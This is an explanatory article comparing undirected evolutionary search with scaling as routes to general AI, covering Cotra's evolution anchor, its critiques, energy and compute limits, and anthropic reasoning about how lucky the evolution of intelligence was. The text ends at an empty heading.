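# Undirected search versus scaling as routes to general AI capability

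## What do undirected search and scaling mean as routes to general AI?

Undirected search and scaling are two proposed routes to general artificial intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual work. Undirected search means trying out changes to a design without knowing beforehand which will help. The standard example is biological evolution, which produced the human mind. Scaling takes a learning method that already works and gives it more computing power, more data and a bigger model. Which route could work depends on how hard general AI is to reach, and people disagree about that. One view is that it depends on some particular structure that only a search like evolution's could find, and that no company or state could afford such a search. Another is that bigger versions of present methods will get there, perhaps with a few new ideas.

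General AI differs from transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) gives the example of a fairly narrow program that searches arrangements of atoms and works out how to manufacture things with atomic precision, which would transform the world without being general. The argument from evolution concerns general intelligence, so even if it is sound, narrower systems could come first and change a great deal.

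### How developers build current systems

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a weight. Weights make up most of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs an objective, a score to improve, such as the error a model makes when it predicts the next word of a text. The usual method is gradient descent. If θ is the list of all parameters and L(θ) is the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇L(θ) holds one number per parameter, showing how steeply the error rises or falls as that parameter increases. Most people in the field use "training" to mean repeating this step very many times.

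The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human-made data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Researchers measure the computation used in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Ajeya Cotra's "evolution anchor", an estimate of the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution leading to humans, is about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^15 times as much.

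Scaling originally meant larger pretraining runs. Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's error to its size, data and compute, gave developers a reason to pay for these runs. The term now also covers post-training and extra computation at the time of use, to which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025.

Gradient descent sets the parameters, but someone still has to choose the architecture (how the units connect), the learning rule, the objective and the data. Making those choices is also a search, an outer loop in which each proposed design is trained and tested in an inner loop. In evolution, the outer loop was selection over genomes and the inner loop was learning within each animal's lifetime. In today's laboratories, people mostly run the outer loop and gradient descent runs the inner one, so anyone who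 claims that AI needs blind search has to specify which loop they mean.

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, quoted in Langdon's genetic-programming bibliography, Alan Turing described an evolutionary search over combinations of genes, "the criterion being survival value". He thought intellectual activity consisted mainly of various kinds of search. Turing (1950) developed this into a proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind, teach it, see how well it learns, and then try another. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". People still disagree about whether experimenters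 can trace the causes that matter.

### How much information guides each step

Search methods range from using almost no information to using a lot. A toy example for comparing them is a design with 100 on–off switches and exactly one correct combination of settings.

Random sampling draws each candidate independently of the earlier ones. If a fraction p of candidates is good, finding one takes 1/p tries on average, which for the switches is 2^100, or about 10^30. Turing compared random sampling with systematic search on the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 does, so counting up from 51 takes 31 tries, while random draws would take about 150. But he argued that random search does well when satisfactory answers are plentiful, and he expected this to hold for learning machines.

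Good solutions are sometimes plentiful. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the parameters of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Near the larger models, variants that did better on particular tasks were common enough for random guessing to work as a post-training method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar trial on 18 models, which made 300 random variants of each model, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of problems, and tested those on new problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math questions, the search found real improvements in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the chosen variants remained better on the new problems. This is weak support for random search as a route to intelligence, because the search started from models that an enormous directed training run had already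 brought to a point where good variants are common.

Evolution works by blind variation and selection. Mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, but the useful ones spread. This search is undirected, but it can be much faster than random guessing. Consider a puzzle with 100 on/off switches and one correct setting, which would take about 10^30 tries to solve by guessing whole settings at random. If each correct switch raises the score a little, flipping one switch at random and keeping the flip only if the score rises solves the puzzle in about 450 tries. Arguments that treat human intelligence as a random draw from all possible genomes therefore enormously overstate the difficulty of evolving it. However, selection cannot favour a mutation today because it will be useful in combination with nine others later. Evolution therefore depends on stepping stones, intermediate designs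 that are themselves useful and from which the next is reachable. If the score stays flat until all 100 switches are right, selection has nothing to act on and the expected number of tries returns to about 10^30.

Even where selection works, each trial provides little information. Turing noted that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of them given. Natural selection provides roughly one such signal per genome per lifetime.

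Novelty-seeking search keeps candidates because they behave differently from anything tried before. Each step uses a record of past behaviour, which plain selection doesn't use, but no measure of progress towards a goal. The method's place in the ranking is therefore somewhat approximate.

Gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than selection does. One forward and one backward pass through a network show which way to adjust every parameter, and a large model has billions of parameters. If the switches in the toy puzzle were smooth dials, a single step would move all 100 the right way. However, the gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Where small changes don't affect the score, the gradient is zero and gradient descent gets stuck, just as selection does.

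An experiment with evolution strategies, a family of methods that imitate mutation and selection, gives a sense of how the two routes differ in the computation they need. These methods add random noise v to the parameters μ, score each noisy copy with a fitness function f, and move μ along the average of v·f(μ + σv), where σ sets the size of the noise. They don't use the derivative of f. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small language model this way. They found that pretraining needed large populations, and used up to 1,048,576 noisy copies, whereas well-known earlier work had stopped at 1,440. Their model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a comparison model trained with gradients. The result is striking, but the two models had different architectures, the gradient method was basic, and both scores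 are poor by current standards. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of objectives and with small enough noise, the update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. Random variation averaged over enough candidates can therefore estimate a gradient, but it takes a lot of computation.

A researcher's insight ranks highest because it can change many things together for a reason, and so cross a stretch where every intermediate step scores zero. It is less clear how much insight research contains. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on TsviBT's essay, observes that experts often find a good experiment by intuition, using whatever parts are available, without clear understanding. He adds that if no new parts appear and people have tried most of the simple combinations, more blind tinkering becomes less likely to succeed.

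### Three claims and four positions

The strong search thesis holds that general AI is out of reach because only a search on evolution's scale could find it. It needs three separate claims:

- **Structure:** general intelligence requires some specific architecture, learning rule or built-in knowledge that is rare among possible designs.
- **Signal:** directed methods, meaning both gradient descent and deliberate design by researchers, get no usable indication of which way that structure lies.
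- **Price:** finding it blindly costs more than anyone can pay.

The thesis requires all three claims to be true, so it is less likely than it first sounds. Someone who gave the structure claim a 50% chance, the signal claim a 50% chance if structure matters, and the price claim a 50% chance if both of the others hold would give the thesis a one in eight chance.

If the structure claim is false, many designs can produce general AI, probably including ones already in use, and the natural conclusion is that scaling is enough. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* comes close to this position. It treats extrapolation from the scaling of language models as the best forecast, but allows that a new design may be necessary.

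If general intelligence needs a special structure but the signal claim is false, training may find the structure by itself, or people may find it. Those who think scaling will work once researchers add a few ideas expect people to find it. Astral Codex Ten places two prominent critics of language models close to this view: Yann LeCun, who expects general AI to come from another kind of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, who expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. TsviBT also thinks general AI will come from people combining significant ideas about intelligence, but suspects that some of those ideas are still missing and may take decades to find. The signal claim also holds only if people can't copy the structure from what evolution has already produced. They can study those results in brains and in human writing. TsviBT concedes this but doubts that such evidence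 reveals much, and likens the task to working out how a metal-casting machine works from commodity prices.

If the price claim alone fails, general AI needs an open-ended search, one that keeps producing new and interesting results without a fixed final objective, and somebody can afford to run it. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, is the clearest advocate of a programme along these lines. He proposed algorithms that learn their own architectures and learning rules and generate their own training environments. He thought this approach was more likely to reach general AI first than the "manual" path of inventing dozens or hundreds of components and fitting them together, though he thought the manual path had a chance too. Part of his case was that evolution proves the approach can work. He accepted that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and left open how to reproduce what made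 it succeed using only as much computation as people can afford.

The last position accepts all three claims, and so holds that general AI needs undirected search but that this search takes more computation than anyone can supply. Few writers defend it outright, and the closest argument concerns learning from data, not evolution. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claimed a formal proof that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagined an engineer who has samples of situations paired with human behaviour and must find a program, below a given length, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argued that a method that could always do this efficiently could also distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program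 predicts much better than a coin toss, which is known to be a hard problem.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The hard problem allows arbitrary data, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to defeat prediction, while human behaviour is highly structured. If human behaviour were replaced with the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify them. Networks have done so since 2012, using an architecture whose built-in assumptions suited images. Guerzhoy concludes that a sound proof would have to address learners whose assumptions suit the task, even where a "blind" search would be hopeless. This seems decisive against the proof, but it does not show that human-level intelligence is learnable,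 and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

More often, people assign the pessimistic position only part of their probability. In July 2023, TsviBT gave general AI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 or so years after that, but warned that these figures were little more than guesses. The remaining half or so is for later or never, and covers the collapse of civilisation, a small chance that humanity agrees to hold off, and the possibility that general AI is very hard to make. Only the last of these could include the strong search thesis, and TsviBT gave no separate probability for it.

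## How much computation did evolution use, and could anyone repeat it?

Most discussion of how much computation an evolution-sized search would need starts from the evolution anchor in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing the task with several biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor is the largest of these, and counts the computation performed by every animal nervous system during the evolution that led to humans.

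### How Cotra reached 10^41 FLOP

The estimate multiplies a length of time, a number of animals and a speed per animal. Virtually all animals have neurons, so nervous systems are probably about as old as the animal kingdom, or around 600 million years. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16. For the number of animals she uses nematodes, a phylum of small worms, of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any time. She credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second. A well-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (the junctions between neurons), so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second. The product is:

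10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The anchor mostly counts computation in very small brains, nearly all of them in animals that were not our ancestors. Seven billion people, at about 10^15 FLOP per second each, together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, which is close to the worms' 10^25. But people have been numerous for only a very small fraction of evolutionary time, while tiny animals have probably always been about as common as they are now.

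Cotra thought AI would probably need less computation than this. Assuming the architectures and algorithms of 2020, she gave an 80% probability to lower requirements, most of them with central estimates between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, and 10% to a requirement about equal to the evolution anchor. She gave the remaining 10% to a higher requirement, and her forecast treats that case as one with no transformative AI this century. She thought a probability closer to 25% could be defensible for that case, but did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

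She kept the figure low for several reasons. Machine learning had already made substantial progress on skills that evolution selected for strongly, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. On the anchor's scale, that is less than a second of evolution (a 10^26 FLOP training run is ten seconds), so AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. This is good evidence that evolution was a wasteful way to get those skills. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, partly because AlphaStar's designers supplied an architecture and a task, while evolution had no designers.

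Cotra also pointed to obvious waste in natural selection and to the size of the run. With 10^41 FLOP, researchers could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020 and still have enough computation left to use far more data. Few experts have considered whether a run like that would work, so she doubted anyone could be confident it would fail. That seems a fair reply to a confident pessimist, but it gives no reason to expect success.

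### An earlier estimate that counted neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate eight years earlier in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They started with 10^19 insects and gave each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, a high figure since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much biological detail matters. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, and an electrically realistic one 1.2 million. Modelling the neuron's separate compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude, while treating groups of neurons together could lower the simplest model's figure by two or three orders of magnitude.

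They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of this in one year, and gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. These are speeds, so they aren't directly comparable to Cotra's total. The low end also looks like a mistake, because simulating 10^25 neurons at one FLOP per second each, a billion times faster than real time, would take 10^34 FLOP per second. With that correction, a one-year run would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is at the bottom of this range, so the two estimates roughly agree if one FLOP per second is enough for a neuron. The higher totals come from simulating more biological detail.

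Shulman and Bostrom also cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Baum was arguing that evolution could not have worked by brute force, and the numbers support this. That many tries might be enough to guess the 100 switches of the toy puzzle, but the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is equivalent to six billion switches. So 10^41 FLOP is the amount of computation used by a search that had stepping stones for at least most of the way.

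### Corrections to the anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation done by brains. It leaves out the environment animals lived in, which existed without anyone having to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of Cotra's figure and tried to quantify them. One critic, Jennifer Lin, argued that a rerun would need a complex environment and simulated bodies, with senses and limbs to connect each brain to its surroundings. She thought this could be a significant part of the total computation but gave no number.

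Nuño Sempere suggested estimating the computation needed to simulate the environment from either the video game Minecraft or a simulation of Earth's atmosphere. Running the hardware for either through a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for brains. But that covers only one copy of the game or one atmosphere. If each of the 10^21 worms needed its own Minecraft-quality surroundings, the environment would require 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than the brains. Animals share a world, so an adequate environment would probably require an amount somewhere in the very wide range between these extremes.

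The highest estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who wanted to simulate life down to its molecules because evolution changes DNA. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, times a million for all other life and the environment, times 10^16 seconds, gives 10^60 FLOP at one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt object that this rate is far too low, that the factor of a million has no stated basis, and that many of the atoms in a human body had no bearing on intelligence. They also spent about 15 hours looking for the coarsest world in which intelligence might still evolve, and made little progress. Cotra herself offered a smaller correction for DNA, conceding that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

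Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment full of reasoning problems would probably be a more efficient place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature. They also thought a good test of a candidate might take far less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime. Researchers would also not need to reinvent cell metabolism, because computers run on electricity.

An artificial search could need less computation than evolution used, for several reasons. Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than the search needs. If a billion animals at a time were enough instead of 10^21, the estimate would fall by twelve orders of magnitude to 10^29 FLOP. Nobody knows whether a billion is enough, and a smaller population also produces fewer useful mutations. Natural selection is also noisy, since a cleverer animal can still drown or starve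 before it breeds, whereas an artificial test could measure the wanted skill directly. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that fixing these inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knew. This is probably the most important uncertainty in the calculation, and later work has not narrowed it much. Cotra made no explicit deduction for it. She left her central estimate at 10^41 partly as an "easy fudge", letting the possible reduction offset the computation she had left out.

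Some critics think the anchor measures the wrong thing. Lin would have preferred to estimate how many brain designs evolution had to choose among and how much computation it would take to search them, but brain wiring is so complicated that she did not know how to specify that set. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, so an amount of computation is a poor guide to when the right one will be found. Both objections weaken the case for using 10^41 to predict a date. They matter less when it is used, as here, as a rough estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution's search, although Lin's objection suggests that a search over present-day network designs might not include whatever evolution found.

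### A ceiling from sunlight

Ege Erdil approached the problem from physics, as Ahuja and Schmidt recount. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, this is 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the sun each year and radiates them away again, enough for 10^47 bit erasures a year if everything on the planet, including life, were a perfect computer.

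Erdil then made four deductions:

- A FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude.
- Real physical systems operate far above the minimum, which removes four or five.
- Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which removes two or three.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, which removes two.

He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Using the smallest or largest value for every deduction would give a total between 10^43 and 10^46.

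This is a useful check because Earth's energy budget is known far better than the number of worms or the speed of a neuron. Only the starting figure is a physical limit, though, while the deductions and the 10^45 are estimates. The ceiling also applies to the computation evolution did, which may be less than the computation needed to imitate it. For example, simulating a storm can take more energy than the storm's effect on the animals beneath it would suggest, and Ahuja and Schmidt accept that their approach leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

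They also offer lower ceilings of their own, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, by assuming that Earth turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or a human brain does. These need caution, because a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and at that rate a billion years of Earth's energy would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The 6 × 10^40 figure holds only if less than a millionth of that energy went into computing. That may well be true, but a ceiling should not depend so heavily on it. Estimates of the brain's speed also range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

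Erdil separately allowed up to six more orders of magnitude for selection effects, in case evolution succeeded on Earth only by luck.

### Could anyone pay for it?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, still a reasonable figure for a large run at the end of 2026, is fifteen orders of magnitude short of the anchor. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than this, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the count includes post-training. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from that figure instead would shorten the wait for runs to reach the anchor by only about a year.

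According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, growing by another fifteen orders of magnitude would take about 21 years, so training would reach 10^41 FLOP in the late 2040s. Slower growth would delay this considerably.

| What sets the pace | Growth per year | Years to gain a factor of 10^15 |
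|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, high end of the range | 6× | 19 |
| Frontier training compute, central estimate | 5× | 21 |
| Frontier training compute, low end of the range | 4× | 25 |
| Central estimate, once runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 27 |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5× | 38 |
| Chip performance per dollar, on a fixed budget | 1.49× | 87 |

There are good reasons to expect the growth rates in the slower rows. Part of the fivefold growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of them, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

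The fivefold trend has also depended on training costs that grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million now would cost more than 10^19 dollars in 21 years, over 100,000 times the world's annual economic output. The late 2040s date is therefore only an extrapolation of the trend, not a forecast.

Energy is an even harder limit. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. World energy use in 2010 was about 5.4 × 10^20 joules, so the run would take nearly 200 million years of energy use at that rate, or more than 150 million if consumption has since risen by a fifth. Newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the best chips of that time at 1.4 to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Two more years of 40% improvement, a rate that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also gives, would bring the best to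 about 4 × 10^12. Real training runs get less out of a chip than its rated speed, but even at the full projected efficiency, the run would take about 45 million years of world energy use at the 2010 rate.

Better chips alone can't close this gap. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. With Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the full 10^41 FLOP would take 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules on the best conventional computer that physics allows, or 50 to 500 years of the world's energy use. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less.

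Alan Winfield, a robotics professor, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014). He guessed that simulating and testing one candidate as complex as a human brain would take 10^17 joules, then multiplied by a million to account for population size, generations, other species evolving alongside, and the many attempts that would fail. The total, 10^23 joules, is about 200 years of world energy use at the 2010 rate.

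Winfield's conclusion agrees with the anchor's partly by luck. A million trials is very few for a search by blind variation, and Winfield himself called the number very optimistic, but 10^17 joules now looks far too high for one candidate. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, which a chip at 10^12 FLOP per joule could match using 10^12 joules. At that energy per candidate, Winfield's million trials would take about 0.2% of the world's energy for one year. His conclusion then depends entirely on how many trials the search needs.

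The claim that nobody could gather the resources for evolution's search is likewise right about a faithful rerun but unproven for an efficient one. Suppose a government or a group of companies could devote 1% of the world's yearly energy to a search. At 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, that would supply about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Using it would take roughly 500 times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, a colossal project but not an absurd one. The evolution anchor is ten orders of magnitude higher. If engineers can make the search only five orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution's, it will stay out of reach for a very long time. If they can save ten orders, it becomes barely possible, and if they can save 25, it would need less computation than many training runs companies have already completed.

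### Why cheaper language models need not help

Algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, could shorten the wait. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate of threefold progress a year for 2012 to 2023, and finds roughly 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The newer figure covers how quickly other models reach a level that some model has already reached, so it may not apply to capabilities that no model has reached yet. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, threefold progress would close a gap of fifteen orders of magnitude in about 13 years, and the faster rates would close it in six to eight.

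But these rates describe one kind of system getting cheaper to train. The cost of a blind search is the number of candidates multiplied by the cost of testing each one, and progress in language models mostly lowers the cost of testing designs much like those already in use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which cost about $43,000 to train at the time and about $73 to match with a recent program called nanochat. In its rough breakdown, the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the machine, and 8× from better training data.

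Only the hardware saving would clearly carry over to a rerun of evolution. Better data helps a model that learns from text, but a population that starts with worm-sized brains has no text to learn from. Tuning is specific to one design on one machine, so it may stop helping as a blind search changes the design. Better learning algorithms would help if the candidates learned much as language models do, but then the search would be exploring designs similar to one people already have. A method that needed fewer candidates would help far more, but it would require predicting which changes were promising, and to that extent the search would no longer be blind.

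## Was the evolution of intelligence likely or lucky?

The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is the compute used by one successful search. It is a fair guide to the compute another search would need only if a planet like Earth would usually produce human-level intelligence. If Earth was lucky, most reruns would fail, and the compute needed for another success would have to include the failed runs.

### The argument that evolution sets an upper limit

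The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably produce it too, and before very long. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. The first is that engineers will soon be able to run an evolutionary search as powerful as nature's, which looks doubtful unless they can make the search far more efficient. The second is that evolution has no foresight, so anything it found can't be extremely hard to find, and engineers with theories and plans should be able to find it with less effort and without copying evolution. On this view, evolution's effort is an upper limit on the difficulty of AI. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution and fairly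 easy for modern people.

Both arguments assume that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence can't establish this. They imagine that human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, because small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human brains, or that it might evolve on only one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone able to wonder about the question would live on a planet where intelligence evolved. This bias is called a selection effect, and it doesn't apply to bats' sonar. People would be here whether or not sonar had evolved, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve.

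If a fraction p of suitable planets produces human-level intelligence, a search that starts afresh after every failure needs about 10^41/p FLOP on average. With one success per million planets, that is 10^47 FLOP. Even the best conventional computer that physics allows would need 50 to 500 million years of the world's energy to perform that many operations. Erdil allows up to six orders of magnitude for selection effects, which corresponds to this case, but nothing about the selection effect itself limits it to six.

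### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Whether we can infer anything about p from our existence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

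Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You would be certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and would have a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. If you then learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads becomes 100/101.

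Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see the number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. The low number favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

Suppose you think it equally likely that one suitable planet in ten produces intelligence and that one in a million does. Under self-sampling, if you count members of evolved civilisations as the observers of your kind, your existence doesn't change those odds, and you still give even odds to a search needing 10^42 FLOP and one needing 10^47. Under self-indication, the one-in-ten case becomes 100,000 times as likely as the other because it has 100,000 times as many observers. Compared with the one-in-10^1000 case, the one-in-ten case is favoured by a factor so large that no realistic biological evidence could outweigh it.

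The self-indication assumption favours easier evolution only up to a point. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find that theirs took over four billion years, as ours did. And if civilisations were common, one might have colonised Earth before humans appeared. The assumption still gives almost no weight to extreme luck, so people who accept it have good reason to think evolution's success wasn't a fluke.

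The problem is that anyone who uses this rule must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, if they gave that any chance to begin with. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows a similar problem with a related rule. A prisoner who has never left a cell could use it to become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. That seems far too strong a conclusion about biology to draw without seeing anything outside the cell.

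Brewer and colleagues prefer a rule under which our existence is weak evidence. If there are N suitable sites and each has a chance p of producing observers, the chance of getting any observers is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is close to 1 when p is well above 1/N, and about Np when p is far below 1/N. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of p much smaller than 1/N, but little evidence for or against larger ones. With 10^24 sites, roughly one for every star in the observable universe, a chance of one in 10^1000 looks very unlikely, but one in a million remains entirely possible. The universe may also be much larger than the part we can observe, which would weaken even this limit.

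Some researchers count our existence as evidence that life starts easily. Whitmire, as summarised in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), argues that we should judge evidence we already have as if we didn't yet know it. Before learning whether Earth had life, we would have thought life there more likely if life starts easily, so finding it should raise our confidence that it does. This reasoning would work if Earth had been picked in advance, but we are asking about Earth because we live here. It is safer to treat our existence as nearly uninformative and look at when things evolved and whether they evolved more than once, since this selection effect leaves that evidence intact.

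### What the timing can reveal

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the sun will keep shining. Biology and stellar physics have little to do with each other, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long. If it typically took much less time, we should have evolved earlier. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes far longer than stars last, in which case most planets never produce it and the few that do usually produce it late.

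Carter's explanation, the hard-steps model, is that intelligence needs several unlikely steps in a fixed order. Let T be the time for which a planet stays habitable, and let step i have a mean waiting time τᵢ much longer than T. A single step then has a chance of about T/τ of happening in time. For n steps, the chance of completing them all is about

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

The n! appears because n events at random moments fall in the required order only once in n! times.

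The best-fitting simulated world in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* has five steps, each with a mean wait of 75 billion years. The chance of completing all five in a window of five billion years is (5/75)^5/120, or about one in 91 million. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps look evenly spaced. For n steps in a window of length T, the average gap is T/(n + 1), here 0.83 billion years, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the window. If each step instead took 75 trillion years on average, success would be 10^15 times rarer, but the gaps on successful planets would look the same. The timing is therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

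The timing of human evolution limits how many hard steps there could have been. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared with a fifth of that time remaining. The chance that n hard steps all finish that early, given that they all finish, is 0.8ⁿ, which is 33% for five steps, 21% for seven, and only about 2 × 10^-10 for a hundred. So luck could have produced a few enormous leaps, but it probably didn't speed up evolution at hundreds of points. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, about six million years ago. If there were five hard steps in all and the last was recent, the chance that a second also falls in those six million years is about 0.5%.

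That last inference is less secure than the arithmetic suggests. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the model to include catastrophes that undo earlier steps. If these hit complex life harder than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present, and the last 500 million years could include hard steps that researchers have overlooked. Shulman and Bostrom had considered such setbacks but thought that, at plausible rates, they would have only a modest effect.

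The model also changes the estimate of how much computation a simulated search would need, because a simulation isn't limited by the lifetime of a sun. In the five-step example, a search that restarted from scratch every five billion years would need about 91 million attempts. One that kept going would finish after 375 billion years on average, as long as 75 attempts. Estimates based on the low odds per planet can therefore greatly overstate the computation needed by a search that keeps its progress. This advantage disappears if evolution can reach dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an early type of nervous system that spreads everywhere, can't develop into anything like a human brain, and leaves no room for a better type to appear. A search stuck like that would have to go back to an earlier point.

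### How strong is the case for bad odds?

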